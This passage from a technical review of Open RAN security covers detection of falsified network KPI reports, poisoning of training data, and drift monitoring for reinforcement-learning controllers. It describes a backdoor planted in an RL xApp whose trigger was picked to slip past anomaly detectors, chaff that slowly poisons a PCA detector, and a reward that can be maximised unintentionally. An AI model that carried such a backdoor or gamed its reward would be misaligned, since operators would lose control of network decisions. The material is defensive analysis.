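The classifier may also have learned to recognise artificial data. Real throughput usually changes gradually from one second to the next, while values drawn independently from a distribution jump around. The researchers could test for this with a factor of 1.0, which would replace true values with artificial ones of the same average size. If the classifier still raised alarms, it would be reacting to how the researchers generated the data. Its inputs also included the time and the phone's identifier, so it could have learned which phones had false values in the training data.

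### Checking reports before other xApps use them

In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) turned the classifier into an xApp that checks reports before other xApps use them. It receives the reports from the base stations, examines each phone's latest ten records and stores those it classifies as healthy in a shared database that the other xApps read. Suspicious records go to a separate unit, which discarded them in the tests.

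The other two layers protect against different threats. One searches incoming messages for 100 known attack patterns, but it would let through a well-formed message containing a false number. The other checks whether anyone has altered a running xApp.

The researchers again used an emulator with 50 phones and the same factors. They trained the model on 80% of an earlier recording, then altered reports as they streamed from the emulator to the controller.

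| Factor applied to mean and covariance | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

The researchers compared the LSTM with three other neural networks: a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a one-dimensional convolutional network and a small Transformer. All detected more than 97.9% of false records, with false alarm rates typically no higher than 0.07%. The convolutional network took 0.05 milliseconds per record, against 0.15 for the LSTM, but raised more false alarms. The choice of neural network therefore mattered little on these data. The comparison did not include a simple statistical rule as a baseline.

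The detection rate hardly depended on the size of the falsification. Ten records may be enough to expose even a 20% increase, or all the networks may have detected the artificial pattern of the false values.

Fifty phones that report every second produce 4.32 million records a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.01% would mean about 432 false alarms a day. Discarding these isolated records would do little harm. The researchers also propose blocking a base-station unit when its reports deviate greatly from normal, but did not test this. One false alarm could then cut a healthy unit off from the controller. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring many suspicious records from several phones before blocking a unit.

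Detecting a falsification also takes longer than the processing time. When the first false record arrives, the other nine in the sequence are still true. The published detection rates are averages over all false records, so they don't show how many seconds pass before the first alarm. The delay matters for traffic steering because a single false report could be enough to move a phone to another cell.

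### Verified data or faster data

Running all the checks on the reports delayed data to the other xApps by an average of 7.31 milliseconds with 50 phones and 76.74 milliseconds with 500. The table compares these delays with the length of the control loop.

| Length of control loop | Share used by checks, 50 phones | Share used by checks, 500 phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 milliseconds | 7.3% | 77% |
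| 10 milliseconds | 73% | Longer than the loop |

In the tests, reports arrived once a second, so the delay was acceptable even with 500 phones. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of phones, so 1,000 phones would add about 150 milliseconds on the same hardware. With the convolutional network, the detector's share of the delay should be about a third as long.

The system lets the operator give xApps that can't wait for verified data direct access to the raw reports. These xApps then have no protection from false values, even though their fast control loops leave engineers the least time to intervene. An operator could limit the damage by letting an xApp use raw data for small, reversible adjustments and requiring verified data before it switches off a cell or moves many phones.

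The original design in *KPI Poisoning* labels suspicious reports instead of removing them, so each xApp can handle them in its own way. An energy-saving xApp could keep a cell awake whenever that cell's load report is labelled suspicious. If the system discards the report, the xApp has to handle a gap in its data, and a badly designed one might treat the gap as zero load.

### Trusting the controller

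Both studies assume that the RIC, the platform that runs the xApps, is trustworthy. In both, the attacker alters data before it reaches the RIC, either by intercepting reports on the E2 link or by controlling a base-station unit. An attacker who took over the RIC itself could alter the database after the check or switch off the detector, and "verified" data would then be no safer than raw data.

A compromised xApp with permission to write to the database could do similar damage. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) notes that the security documents of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body for Open RAN, describe compromised xApps as a threat but define no integrity check for them after deployment. The paper proposes that the RIC run these checks regularly.

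Alimohammadi and colleagues tested a version of this in their multi-layer system. The RIC sends an xApp a random number, and the xApp combines it with the contents of its program memory to calculate a short code. The RIC calculates the same code from a trusted copy of that memory and compares the two. The system detected every alteration in the tests, and each check after the first took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte of program. But an attacker could keep an unaltered copy in memory to answer the checks while running other code. The method also can't detect a compromised RIC, because the RIC performs the comparison.

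False measurements can also come from phones. Mayhoub and colleagues describe an attacker who uses many compromised phones to send them. The base station and the RIC work correctly and the link is secure, but the values are already false when the phones send them.

### A real surge that looks false

When a crowd arrives at a stadium, throughput and capacity use can rise by far more than the 20% to 50% in the falsification tests. A detector that compares a phone or cell only with its own past may reject these true reports when the xApps most need them.

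The load on nearby cells can help to distinguish the two cases. Suárez-Varela and Lutu (2025), in *Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors*, present c-ANEMON, which predicts how much of its capacity a cell should be using from measurements at its 200 nearest neighbours. A neural network uses the past week to find which neighbours behave most like the cell and how to scale their values. It then calculates a weighted average of the neighbours' scaled current values, $\hat{x}$, and their spread, $\hat{\sigma}$. The alarm condition is

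$$\frac{|x-\hat{x}|}{\hat{\sigma}}>5.$$

Suppose a cell usually has 1.2 times the load of similar neighbours, and the spread is 4 percentage points. During a match, the neighbours' load rises from 40% to 70%, so the cell's predicted load is 84%. A reported load of 86% gives a score of 0.5 and no alarm. If the neighbours had stayed at 40%, the prediction would be 48%, and the same report would score 9.5 and raise an alarm.

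Suárez-Varela and Lutu tested the method on three months of hourly records from 7,890 cells in a European city. During a football match at a stadium with room for more than 80,000 people, the method raised no alarms at the 204 surrounding cells, although their load rose sharply.

This is good evidence that data from neighbouring cells can explain a real surge. But the records contained no deliberate falsifications, so the test doesn't show whether c-ANEMON would have detected a false report during the match. c-ANEMON also doesn't assess a sample when too few neighbours resemble the cell or when the fit to their past values is poor, which excluded 27.3% of samples in the main test. A broken antenna and a false report can both make a cell differ from its neighbours, so an engineer still has to find the cause. An attacker who controls a unit serving many neighbouring cells could also raise all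 their reported values together, which would look like a crowd.

MARRS also uses information from other cells and gives them all equal weight. This may work with six cells, but in a city with thousands, a crowd at one stadium would hardly change the average.

### A falsification within the normal range

A false report can cause harm even when its value looks normal. Suppose an energy-saving xApp puts a cell to sleep when its load is below 20%. If the true load is 22%, a report of 19% would trigger the wrong decision, and 19% may be an ordinary value for that cell. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest in *KPI Poisoning* that smaller falsifications would probably have less impact, which is reasonable on average but doesn't hold near a decision threshold.

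Both studies also tested only false values that were too high. False values that are too low are more dangerous for energy saving, and a classifier trained only on inflated values might not recognise them.

The method can also miss falsification that grows slowly, as the researchers acknowledge. In the earlier prediction example, the error threshold was 3 megabits per second. If each false report is 0.1 megabits per second higher than the last and the model's predictions follow the recent reports, the error can stay near its normal level even after 50 reports, when the total falsification has reached 5 megabits per second.

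An operator could apply the Page-Hinkley test to the signed errors to detect such a gradual rise. It could also compare reports with an older baseline or with reports from neighbouring cells that the attacker doesn't control. For data volume, the operator can check that the reported volume is consistent with the volume carried on the link between the site and the core network. None of these methods can detect a false value that agrees with every available measurement. For decisions with serious consequences, the xApp can leave a margin for error, for example by putting a cell to sleep only at 15% load.

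### When the detector itself drifts

A detector learns what normal reports look like, so it can drift like any other model. New phones and applications change the measurements, and reconfiguring the network can cause many false alarms, as happened on the 5G testbed. If the false alarm rate for 50 phones rose from 0.01% to 1%, false alarms would increase from 432 to 43,200 a day.

The verified database can make this problem worse. If traffic grows and the detector rejects the highest values, the database will understate the load. Retraining the detector only on this database would train it to treat high values as rare, while retraining on all recent reports can let false reports into the training data. A safer approach is to store rejected reports separately and have engineers check a sample before retraining.

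A reference set, a fixed collection of reports known to be true or false, can help to locate the fault. If the detector starts to misclassify these reports, someone has probably changed the model or its software. If it still classifies them correctly but live alarms have increased, the network may have changed or an attack may be under way. Change logs and the location of the alarms can help to narrow down the cause.

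### Tests still needed on live networks

No published study appears to have tested a detector for falsified KPI reports on a live network. The tests of MARRS and the two LSTM studies used simulated or emulated networks, and c-ANEMON's real data were recorded and contained no planted falsifications. The emulator used for the multi-layer system left out radio effects such as fading and interference, which make real measurements fluctuate, so the false alarm rate of 0.01% could be much higher on a live network. Mayhoub and colleagues report that no large public Open RAN datasets exist, which makes it hard for other researchers to check such results.

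An operator could begin with a shadow run, in which the detector receives a copy of the live reports and engineers insert false values into that copy without affecting the xApps. They could vary the size, direction and speed of the falsifications and record how many seconds pass before each alarm. Running the test through several public events and at least one network upgrade would also show how often the detector rejects true reports when conditions change.

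## Corrupted training data in network models

A false report can mislead a running xApp only while the report remains in the recent data that the xApp reads. If the report also enters a training set, it can affect every decision the next version of the model makes. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that tampered KPIs can harm xApps and rApps both in operation and in training. An xApp may need a report within milliseconds, but engineers can hold training data back for weeks while they check it against other evidence.

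### How bad records enter a training set

Many bad records involve no attacker. Mayhoub and colleagues list noise, delayed data, and differences in how vendors define KPIs and how often they report them. Joining such feeds can pair an input with the wrong outcome. Suppose a model is trained to forecast load 15 minutes ahead, but the system that records outcomes stamps each value 15 minutes late. The "future" value in every training pair is then the current one. The model learns to predict that load will stay the same, and it looks almost perfect when engineers test it on the same data.

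Training labels can also be wrong. A fault classifier learns from the causes that engineers enter when they close repair tickets. If busy engineers often pick the first item on the menu, the model learns to predict that cause too often.

Phones can also corrupt training data. Groen and colleagues give the example of a phone that reports low throughput while receiving high throughput, which biases any xApp or rApp that trains on its reports.

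In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a server. The server averages these updates and returns the new model to the sites. Customer data stay at the site, so the server can't inspect the records behind an update. A broken counter may corrupt a site's update, and an attacker who controls a site can send any values.

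### How retraining makes a temporary fault last

Suppose an energy-saving agent forecasts a cell's 18:00 load as the mean of the last 14 days and puts the cell to sleep when the forecast is below 25%. The true load is 40% every day. A counter then fails and reports zero.

After five days of zeros, the forecast is 40 × 9/14 = 25.7%, so the cell stays awake. If engineers repair the counter then, the forecast returns to 40% within two weeks. After six days, the forecast is 22.9% and the agent puts the cell to sleep, so its load really is zero. Repairing the counter no longer helps, because every new record is a correct zero and the forecast keeps falling. Engineers have to wake the cell and remove both the false zeros and the true ones that followed. A forecaster that stopped learning before the fault would have kept predicting 40%.

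Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) point out that retraining a model online to follow drift gives an attacker the opportunity to poison it. They studied attack detectors for industrial plants rather than telecom networks.

The speed of such an attack depends on how quickly the model forgets. Consider a detector that accepts any value within a distance R of the mean of its n training records, then adds the accepted value to those records. An attacker repeatedly submits values at the edge of the accepted range. If the detector keeps all its records, m false values move the mean by about

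$$R\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

If a detector holds n records and drops a random old one for each new one, an attacker who adds m false values, each a distance R from the current mean, moves the mean by about Rm/n. Starting with 1,000 records, moving the mean by 3R takes about 3,000 false values in this design, but about 19,000 if the detector keeps every record. Honest records arriving in between would slow both attacks. Keeping every record makes the detector harder to corrupt, but also slower to follow a real change in traffic.

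Retraining on clean data may not undo all the damage if the operator keeps input features and training settings that were chosen using corrupted data. Luo Chen, Segura and colleagues analysed altered training data in an end-to-end mobile network scenario. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, work led by Luo-Chen also found that poisoned data can affect the choice of features and settings.

### ANTIDOTE: slow contamination of a backbone detector

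*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoned training data in a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. The detector looks for unusual traffic, such as a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with more data than it can handle.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each measurement is a list y of the loads on all links, minus their averages. Most of the variation follows a few patterns, such as the daily rise and fall of many links together. PCA learns these patterns from past traffic, and the detector treats them as normal. Let Py be the part of a measurement that the normal patterns can reproduce. The detector raises an alarm when the remainder is too large:

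$$\lVert y-Py\rVert^2>Q.$$

A flood adds traffic to every link along one path. This combination of links normally isn't among the main patterns that PCA finds, so most of the flood appears in the remainder. An attacker can prepare for a flood by sending irregular extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same path while the detector is collecting training data. PCA's main patterns are those that capture the most variation, so the chaff tilts one of them towards the path, and less of the later flood appears in the remainder.

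Suppose a flood adds a change of length 10 and the alarm level Q is 64, so the alarm sounds when the remainder is longer than 8. If the flood is at right angles to all the normal patterns, the remainder is the full 10 and the alarm sounds. If poisoning has reduced the angle to 45°, the remainder is 10 × sin 45°, or about 7.1, and the same flood doesn't trigger the alarm.

In an earlier test, the same research group used traffic measured every five minutes on Abilene's 54 links. After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. The group then corrupted the training data with chaff, which is junk traffic added to mislead the detector. Chaff was most effective when more of it was added at times when the first link on the path was already busy. The miss rate doubled when this chaff raised traffic on the path's links by an average of 4%, and reached 24% when it raised traffic by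 10%.

In a "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker starts with a small amount of chaff and increases it over several rounds of retraining. Each new model accepts slightly more chaff as normal, so the next increase stands out less. The attack takes somewhat longer but needs far less added traffic.

The robust version of the detector replaces variance with a median-based measure of spread, which limits the influence of a few extreme measurements. Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate contamination brought the standard detector close to random guessing, while the robust version held evasion to a much lower level. They simulated the attacks on recorded traffic, and the result concerns one type of detector, but it is strong evidence that the way a model summarises its training data can matter as much as the effort put into cleaning them.

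### A backdoor in an Open RAN controller

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, tested poisoned training on a reinforcement-learning agent that divides each base station's 50 resource blocks among three services. In their scenario, the attacker is a company that trains the xApp and offers it in a marketplace. The company aims to plant a backdoor that makes the agent give broadband users only three blocks whenever the trigger, a chosen combination of KPI values, appears.

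The training data came from the Colosseum emulator and covered 73 hours of measurements from seven base stations, with 35.5 million observations after cleaning. The attacker's software writes the trigger values into the KPIs in 0.5% to 25% of the training observations and changes the reward so that choosing three blocks appears beneficial. The researchers compared two methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets sets the false reward after a training episode ends, based on what happened in it.

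With SleeperNets, the agent obeyed the trigger up to about 90% of the time, while the rate with TrojDRL always stayed below 5%. When poisoned xApps ran on a live emulated network, user throughput fell by an average of 87%. A drop of that size would leave a broadband user who normally gets 4 megabits per second with about half a megabit per second.

One trigger used impossible values, such as a throughput of −2, which any basic validity check would reject. The other set the number of connected phones to 19 and the power headroom, a phone's spare transmission power, to 15. Lacava and colleagues chose these values because they fall within the normal ranges and could escape an anomaly detector.

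A simple check could still catch them, however. The clean data contained no observation with 19 phones, and the power headroom was always either 0 or 31. Checking against a list of the values that occur in trusted data would have flagged both the phone count and the power headroom. An attacker could evade this check by combining two values that are each common but rarely occur together.

The attacker also needs access at two points, first to poison the training and then to make the trigger appear in live reports, for example by altering data on the E2 link. The researchers removed an earlier version's autoencoder to see the effect of the poison more clearly, so an agent that keeps it could respond differently.

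### False reports from phones

A survey by Mayhoub and colleagues describes Megarry and colleagues' defence against false reports from compromised phones. The defence uses one xApp to analyse the risk from phones, another to detect misbehaviour, and an rApp to manage the network's resilience. The survey gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for this defence, so it can't be ranked against the detectors for falsified E2 reports.

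A defence against false reports has to account for where they are concentrated. Suppose ten phones use a small cell at night and each gets 20 megabits per second. If four of them report 2, the average falls to 12.8, and a model that learns from this average will treat the cell as slow. In a network with a million phones, those four are 0.0004% of the total, so a network-wide test would not detect them. The median report in that cell would still be 20, but it would fall to 2 if six phones were compromised.

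Engineers can check the throughput a phone reports against the base station's record of how much data it delivered to that phone. They have no such check for signal-strength reports, so they should give those reports less weight in training when no other evidence supports them.

### Provenance and completeness

The easiest check, done before any statistical analysis, is to confirm that each record includes the device that produced it, the time, and the software version and configuration in use. Mayhoub and colleagues call for standard data models that include origin and timestamps. With this information, engineers can exclude everything that a broken collector produced, or find the records made before a KPI's definition changed.

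The daily count of missing reports should also be broken down by cell. A network of 10,000 cells that each send a report every 15 minutes should produce 960,000 reports a day. If 4,800 are missing, the loss is only 0.5%. But if they all come from the same 50 cells, the model gets no data from those cells that day.

Provenance shows where a record came from but not whether it is true. If a properly identified base station has a broken counter or has been compromised, its false records will still have correct provenance.

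### Outlier tests

The next check compares records with each other, or federated updates with other updates. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. Software can remove records that lie far from the centre of their class or disagree with similar records, or it can compare doubtful records with a small set known to be clean.

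A test that uses the mean and standard deviation can miss an outlier because the outlier changes both. Suppose five sites send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 10 for one model parameter. The mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so the value 10 is only two standard deviations above the mean. With five sites, no value can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that rejects updates beyond three would never reject anything.

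Medians avoid the problem. The median update is 1.0, and the median distance from it is 0.1. The value 10 is 9 away from the median update, which is 90 times the median distance.

An unusual model update may still reflect real traffic. A ski resort in the first week of the season, or a stadium with a new type of event, can have traffic unlike any other site's, and its update would look the same as an attacker's. Mayhoub and colleagues note that differences between parts of the network make models transfer poorly, so some legitimate updates will always differ from the rest. Engineers can check evidence outside the update, such as the traffic volume on the link between the site and the core network. If that confirms the unusual traffic, a separate model for such sites may be better than including them in the shared one.

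Outlier tests also miss contamination that stays within the normal range, as the slow attack on the backbone detector did.

### Robust averaging

Some bad updates will pass the outlier test, so the server can also combine updates in a way that limits the influence of each one. The next table compares the ordinary mean, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values, and the median.

| Updates from five sites | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
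|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 10 | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 10, 10 | 4.6 | 4.03 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 10, 10, 10 | 6.38 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.1 |

An attacker who controls one of five sites can set the mean to any value. If the other four sites' values sum to 4, for example, sending 21 makes the mean 5. The trimmed mean withstands one bad site and the median withstands two, but three bad sites can control the median. The median can also be corrupted without an attacker if three sites install the same faulty software.

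In the last row, two of the three sites that send 1.1 are working together. They move the median from 1.0 to 1.1 without sending unusual values. Updates from honest sites will counteract this shift in later rounds as the model's errors grow, but the shared model can remain somewhat biased.

The median also discards the ski resort's update, even though it is honest. The shared model receives an update of 1.0 in every round, so it learns nothing from the resort's traffic and its forecasts there stay poor.

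Robust averaging can also conflict with privacy. Mayhoub and colleagues list secure aggregation among the protections for federated learning in Open RAN. In its usual form, it gives the server only the sum of the updates, so that nobody can infer customer data from a single site's update. A server that receives only the sum, 14, can't calculate the median or identify the site that sent 10.

When all the data are in one place, an operator can get a similar effect by splitting them. Losada and colleagues tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. They used a standard benchmark of 50,000 training images of everyday objects, rather than telecom data, and poisoned between 5% and 40% of the images. To choose the number of parts, they poisoned 20%. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed above 80%, although the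 attack still caused some errors. More parts gave better protection but lower accuracy, because each model had less data to learn from.

One altered record can change only one model, and so only one vote. If 12 models give the right answer and three give the same wrong one, an attacker has to change at least five votes to make the wrong answer win, which takes altered records in five different parts. This guarantee is useful against a few bad records, but not when 20% of the records are bad. The method assigned images to parts by a calculation on their content, so each part of about 3,300 images would have contained about 670 poisoned ones. At that level, voting helps only if the 15 models make different mistakes.

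For network data, an operator could split the records by region or by collector instead. A broken collector would then affect one vote rather than all 15. However, a model trained only on rural cells performs poorly on city traffic. Running 15 models also takes more computing power, and Losada and colleagues mainly aimed to draw attention to the energy that such defences use.

### Testing the new model on a reference set

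After training, engineers can test the new model on a reference set of trusted cases and compare its score with the current model's. Because this tests the trained model itself, it can reveal damage from any cause.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 cases, the current model gets 900 right, and engineers reject any new model that gets fewer than 880. A model whose true accuracy has fallen to 85% would almost always fail. But suppose 20 of the cases come from stadium cells, and the current model gets 18 of those right. If poisoned data have made the new model wrong on all 20, but it does as well as the current model on the rest, it gets 882 right and passes. Engineers should set a separate limit for each important type of cell, with enough cases of each type to make the limit meaningful.

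A hidden fault affects the score only if a test case triggers it. The poisoned Open RAN agent could do well on any number of ordinary records, because none combine 19 phones with a power headroom of 15. Engineers can add artificial cases to search for such triggers. The emulator data describe 20 KPIs, so testing ten values of each would give 19,000 combinations of two KPIs, which are easy to run, and 1.14 million combinations of three. The search would miss a trigger that involves more KPIs or lies between the test values. Engineers would also have to decide which responses are suspicious.

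If the reference set's cases come from the same corrupted feed as the training data, a model scores better on the test by learning the fault. If the network has changed since engineers assembled the set, the test can reject a model that has correctly learned the new conditions. Engineers should update the set with cases from independently checked measurements, and the retraining software should not have permission to change those cases.

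### A shadow run before release

A reference set covers only situations that engineers thought to include, so the last check is a shadow run on live data. Engineers compare the new model's outputs with the current model's and score both once the true values are known. If the two models suddenly disagree about one group of cells, the training records for those cells are a good place to start looking for bad data.

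Agreement between the old and new models is weaker evidence, because both may have trained on the same false records. The live feed can also contain the fault that corrupted the training data, and the new model may then score better than the old one.

A test run before release can reveal only problems that occur during it. If a problem appears only during events that occur at random about once a month, a two-week run has a 37% chance of including one, and a two-month run has an 86% chance. An attacker with a backdoor can avoid detection during the run by waiting to trigger it until the operator has released the model.

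An operator should keep the previous model and its training records after releasing a new one. If the new model fails, engineers can restore the old one at once and retrain without the suspect data. If the contamination built up slowly, however, the previous model may have been trained on some of the corrupted data too, and engineers may have to go back several versions to find a clean one.

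## Agents that act on the network: reinforcement learning and language models

Deciding whether to restore an earlier version is harder for an agent that controls the network than for a forecasting model that only informs planners. The agent changes the traffic when it moves phones between cells or puts cells to sleep, so engineers have to judge it by data it helped to produce.

### How a load-balancing agent creates its own drift

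The reinforcement-learning agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) balances load by adjusting cell offsets, which spreads phones more evenly over neighbouring cells. A phone normally moves from cell A to cell B when B's signal is stronger than A's by a set margin. The network adds the offset, in decibels, to B's signal before comparing the two. With a margin of 3 decibels and an offset of 4, a phone moves even if B's signal is slightly weaker, so phones at the edge of A switch to B.

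Suppose A is 90% busy and B is 40% busy, and each carries 2 megabits per second per percentage point of load. The agent raises B's offset, and phones using 40 megabits per second in total move from A to B. They are further from B than its other phones and receive weaker signals, so B carries only 1.6 megabits per second for them per percentage point of load.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic at A (megabits per second) | 180 | 140 |
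| Load at A | 90% | 70% |
| Traffic at B (megabits per second) | 80 | 120 |
| Load at B | 40% | 65% |
| Traffic at both cells (megabits per second) | 260 | 260 |

No customer has changed their behaviour, but a test on the inputs would find feature drift at both cells. There is concept drift too. A model that learned B's old ratio of traffic to load would predict a load of 60% when the actual load is 65%. An engineer who looked only at the alarms might suspect a fault at A or a crowd near B, even though the agent is working as intended.

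The total traffic at the two cells stays about the same, so engineers can monitor it to detect changes the agent did not cause. The agent can still affect the total, because phones may download more once A is less congested. Engineers can also give the monitor the agent's command log, so that it compares B's load only with earlier periods that had the same offset.

Retraining is also harder. If the agent has raised B's offset every evening for months, recent data contain no evenings without the increase, so a new version trained on them can't learn whether the higher offset still helps. The agent could try other settings to find out, but Li, Thomas and colleagues (2021) warn in *RLOps* that this exploration is risky on a live network.

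Li and colleagues also point out that agents learning at the same time make the network unpredictable for one another. If an energy-saving agent starts putting a cell to sleep, a load-balancing agent that usually moves users to that cell can no longer do so. Each agent's learning then looks like drift to the other. An operator could make changes easier to trace to their causes by letting only one agent learn at a time.

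### Comparing with cells where the agent is off

An operator can leave the agent off in some cells and use them as a control group, as AT&T does for upgrades. If the agent's advantage shrinks over the months, the agent may have drifted. The comparison is reliable only if the agent doesn't affect the cells where it is off, so it is unreliable for a load-balancing agent, which does affect them.

Suppose two cells each have 40 phones and a capacity of 800 megabits per second, which gives each phone 20. An agent at the first cell moves eight phones to the second, where the agent is off. The first cell's 32 phones now get 25 megabits per second each, and the second cell's 48 phones get 16.7. Compared with the second cell, the agent appears to raise throughput per phone by 50%, but the average over all 80 phones is still 20, so the agent provides no benefit. The comparison would show the same false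 advantage every month.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, describe this problem for internet traffic. Let p be the share of traffic that uses a new method, and let $\mu_{on}(p)$ and $\mu_{off}(p)$ be the average results with and without it. An ordinary comparison measures

$$\mu_{on}(p)-\mu_{off}(p),$$

but the operator wants to know the effect of using the method everywhere:

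$$\mu_{on}(1)-\mu_{off}(0).$$

In the two-cell example, the first difference is 8.3 megabits per second and the second is zero. The two differences are equal only if neither group affects the other.

Spang and colleagues showed in a laboratory how large the error can be. When ten applications shared a congested link, those using two connections got twice the throughput of those using one, however many used two. But when all ten used two connections, each got the same throughput as when all used one, and more data had to be resent. In another test, one of two common methods for setting a sender's speed appeared to give 150% more throughput when few flows used it and 75% less when most did. The two methods performed identically when all traffic used the same one.

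The error can also hide a benefit. During the pandemic, Netflix limited the data rate of its videos to relieve congested networks. On one such network the limit reduced congestion, but a randomised comparison suggested that it did harm, because the limited traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the rest. The benefit did not show in the comparison because the unlimited traffic shared it and took up the freed capacity.

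Phones in neighbouring cells compete for capacity in a similar way, although these experiments did not involve radio cells or learned agents. An operator can reduce the problem by switching the agent on or off for whole areas and ignoring the cells at the edges. In a 10-by-10 block, leaving out the outer ring keeps 64 of the 100 cells. The operator then has to find other areas with similar traffic for comparison, and there are far fewer areas than cells.

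Spang and colleagues also suggest using a gradual roll-out to measure the interference. As an operator extends the agent from 5% of cells to 50%, service in the remaining cells should stay the same if the agent doesn't affect them. If service there gets worse, part of the agent's apparent benefit comes from harming those cells.

### Alternating on and off periods

The operator can instead run a switchback test, switching the agent on and off across a whole area at different times. All phones in the area then have the same treatment at any one time. Spang and colleagues simulated this design and a gradual roll-out using their Netflix data, and found that each removed much of the bias.

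A switchback test can also help distinguish drift from an ordinary change. Suppose phones get 22 megabits per second with the agent on and 20 with it off, an advantage of 10%. During a busy month, the figures fall to 17.6 and 16. Service is worse but the advantage is still 10%, so the agent is probably fine. If the figures were instead 20.2 and 20, the advantage would have shrunk to 1%, and engineers should investigate.

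An agent's advantage can shrink without any fault in the model or its data. *Cells on Autopilot* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts how phones choose cells. It reports that load evens out by itself as the number of phones per cell grows, which leaves the agent less to improve.

The main weakness of alternation is that one period affects the next. When engineers switch the agent off, phones may stay in the cells where it put them, and a sleeping cell takes time to wake, so some of the agent's benefit or harm carries over into the off period. Engineers can discard the first part of each period, but discarding 30 minutes of every two-hour period removes a quarter of their data.

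Longer periods waste less data but provide fewer comparisons. Suppose average throughput varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, and the test lasts two weeks with the agent on for seven days. The standard error of the difference is

$$10\%\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{7}}\approx 5.3\%,$$

so even a real advantage of 10% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Two-hour periods would give 84 of each kind and, with the same variation, a standard error of about 1.5%. This assumes that the periods are independent, which they are not if a bad evening affects several in a row. Engineers should also choose the order at random and balance it across hours and weekdays, because an agent that was always on at weekends would get credit for lighter traffic.

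Both kinds of comparison need something to run when the agent is off, usually the fixed rule it replaced. Li and colleagues recommend choosing this baseline while designing the agent, partly because the baseline can take over if the agent behaves erratically. If the agent works well, some customers get worse service while it is off.

### Signals from a reinforcement-learning controller

Comparisons take days or weeks, so engineers also need signals from the controller itself. A reinforcement-learning controller observes a state, such as the load and signal quality in each cell. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

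The simplest signal of drift is the reward. Li and colleagues expect it to fall as the network moves away from what the controller learned, and suggest retraining when it drops below a threshold. They also warn that the reward doesn't show whether another method would do better, and that a controller can earn a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. In *Cells on Autopilot*, for example, one part of the reward rises as the standard deviation of load across cells falls, so that part would be at its maximum even if every cell were 95% busy. Because of these limits, Li and colleagues recommend also monitoring throughput and delay, and occasionally comparing the controller against a known baseline.

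A second signal is how often the controller takes each action. Groen and colleagues suggest comparing an xApp's decisions with its usual statistical behaviour and raising a warning when they differ. For example, a controller might normally raise an offset in 20% of decisions, leave it alone in 60% and lower it in 20%. If the shares change to 45%, 50% and 5%, the population stability index is about 0.43, well above the usual limit of 0.1. But unusual traffic, such as during a concert, could cause the same change. To check whether the controller itself has changed, engineers can give it a stored set of states and compare its actions with those it took before. If it acts differently in the same states, someone has changed the controller, or it has kept learning.

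Unfamiliar states are a third signal. Software can measure how far each state is from those in the training data, as the similarity score on the reconfigured 5G testbed did. An unfamiliar state is not necessarily harmful. *Cells on Autopilot* trained an agent with 500 phones and tested it, without further training, on 100 to 1,000. The agent achieved better average throughput and load balance than the conventional method at every number tested. The phones' locations may matter more than their number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of such controllers by Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), cites digital-twin work by Li and others in which simulator-trained policies performed worse after the distribution of users changed.

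The fourth signal is the gap between expected and obtained reward. Many controllers learn a value V(s), the total future reward they expect from state s, with later rewards counting for less. If an action in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′, the gap is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. On a network like the one in training, the gaps should average about zero.

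Suppose γ is 0.9, the value is 50 in every ordinary state, and each action earns 5. The gap is 5 + 45 − 50 = 0. In the evening peak, each action earns only 3, but the value of those states is 30, so the gap is 3 + 27 − 30 = 0. Monitoring the reward alone would raise an alarm every evening, but monitoring the gap would not. If a new handover rule reduces the reward in ordinary states to 3.5, the gap there becomes −1.5. A Page-Hinkley test for decreases, with a fixed mean of zero, a tolerance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 20, would detect the change after 21 decisions.

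The gap also disappears if the controller keeps learning. Once it has lowered the value of ordinary states to 35, the gap is 3.5 + 31.5 − 35 = 0, even though service has not improved. Engineers should therefore calculate the gap with a saved copy of the original values.

The next table shows how the four signals might respond to different problems.

| Problem | Reward | Actions | States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
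| New handover rule makes the usual actions less effective | Falls | Little change at first | Mostly familiar at first | Negative |
| Crowd of a kind covered in training | May fall | Change | Familiar but rare | Near zero |
| Faulty update to the controller | Usually falls | Change, even in stored states | Familiar at first | Usually negative |
| Counter used only for the reward reads too low | Falls | No change | Familiar | Negative |

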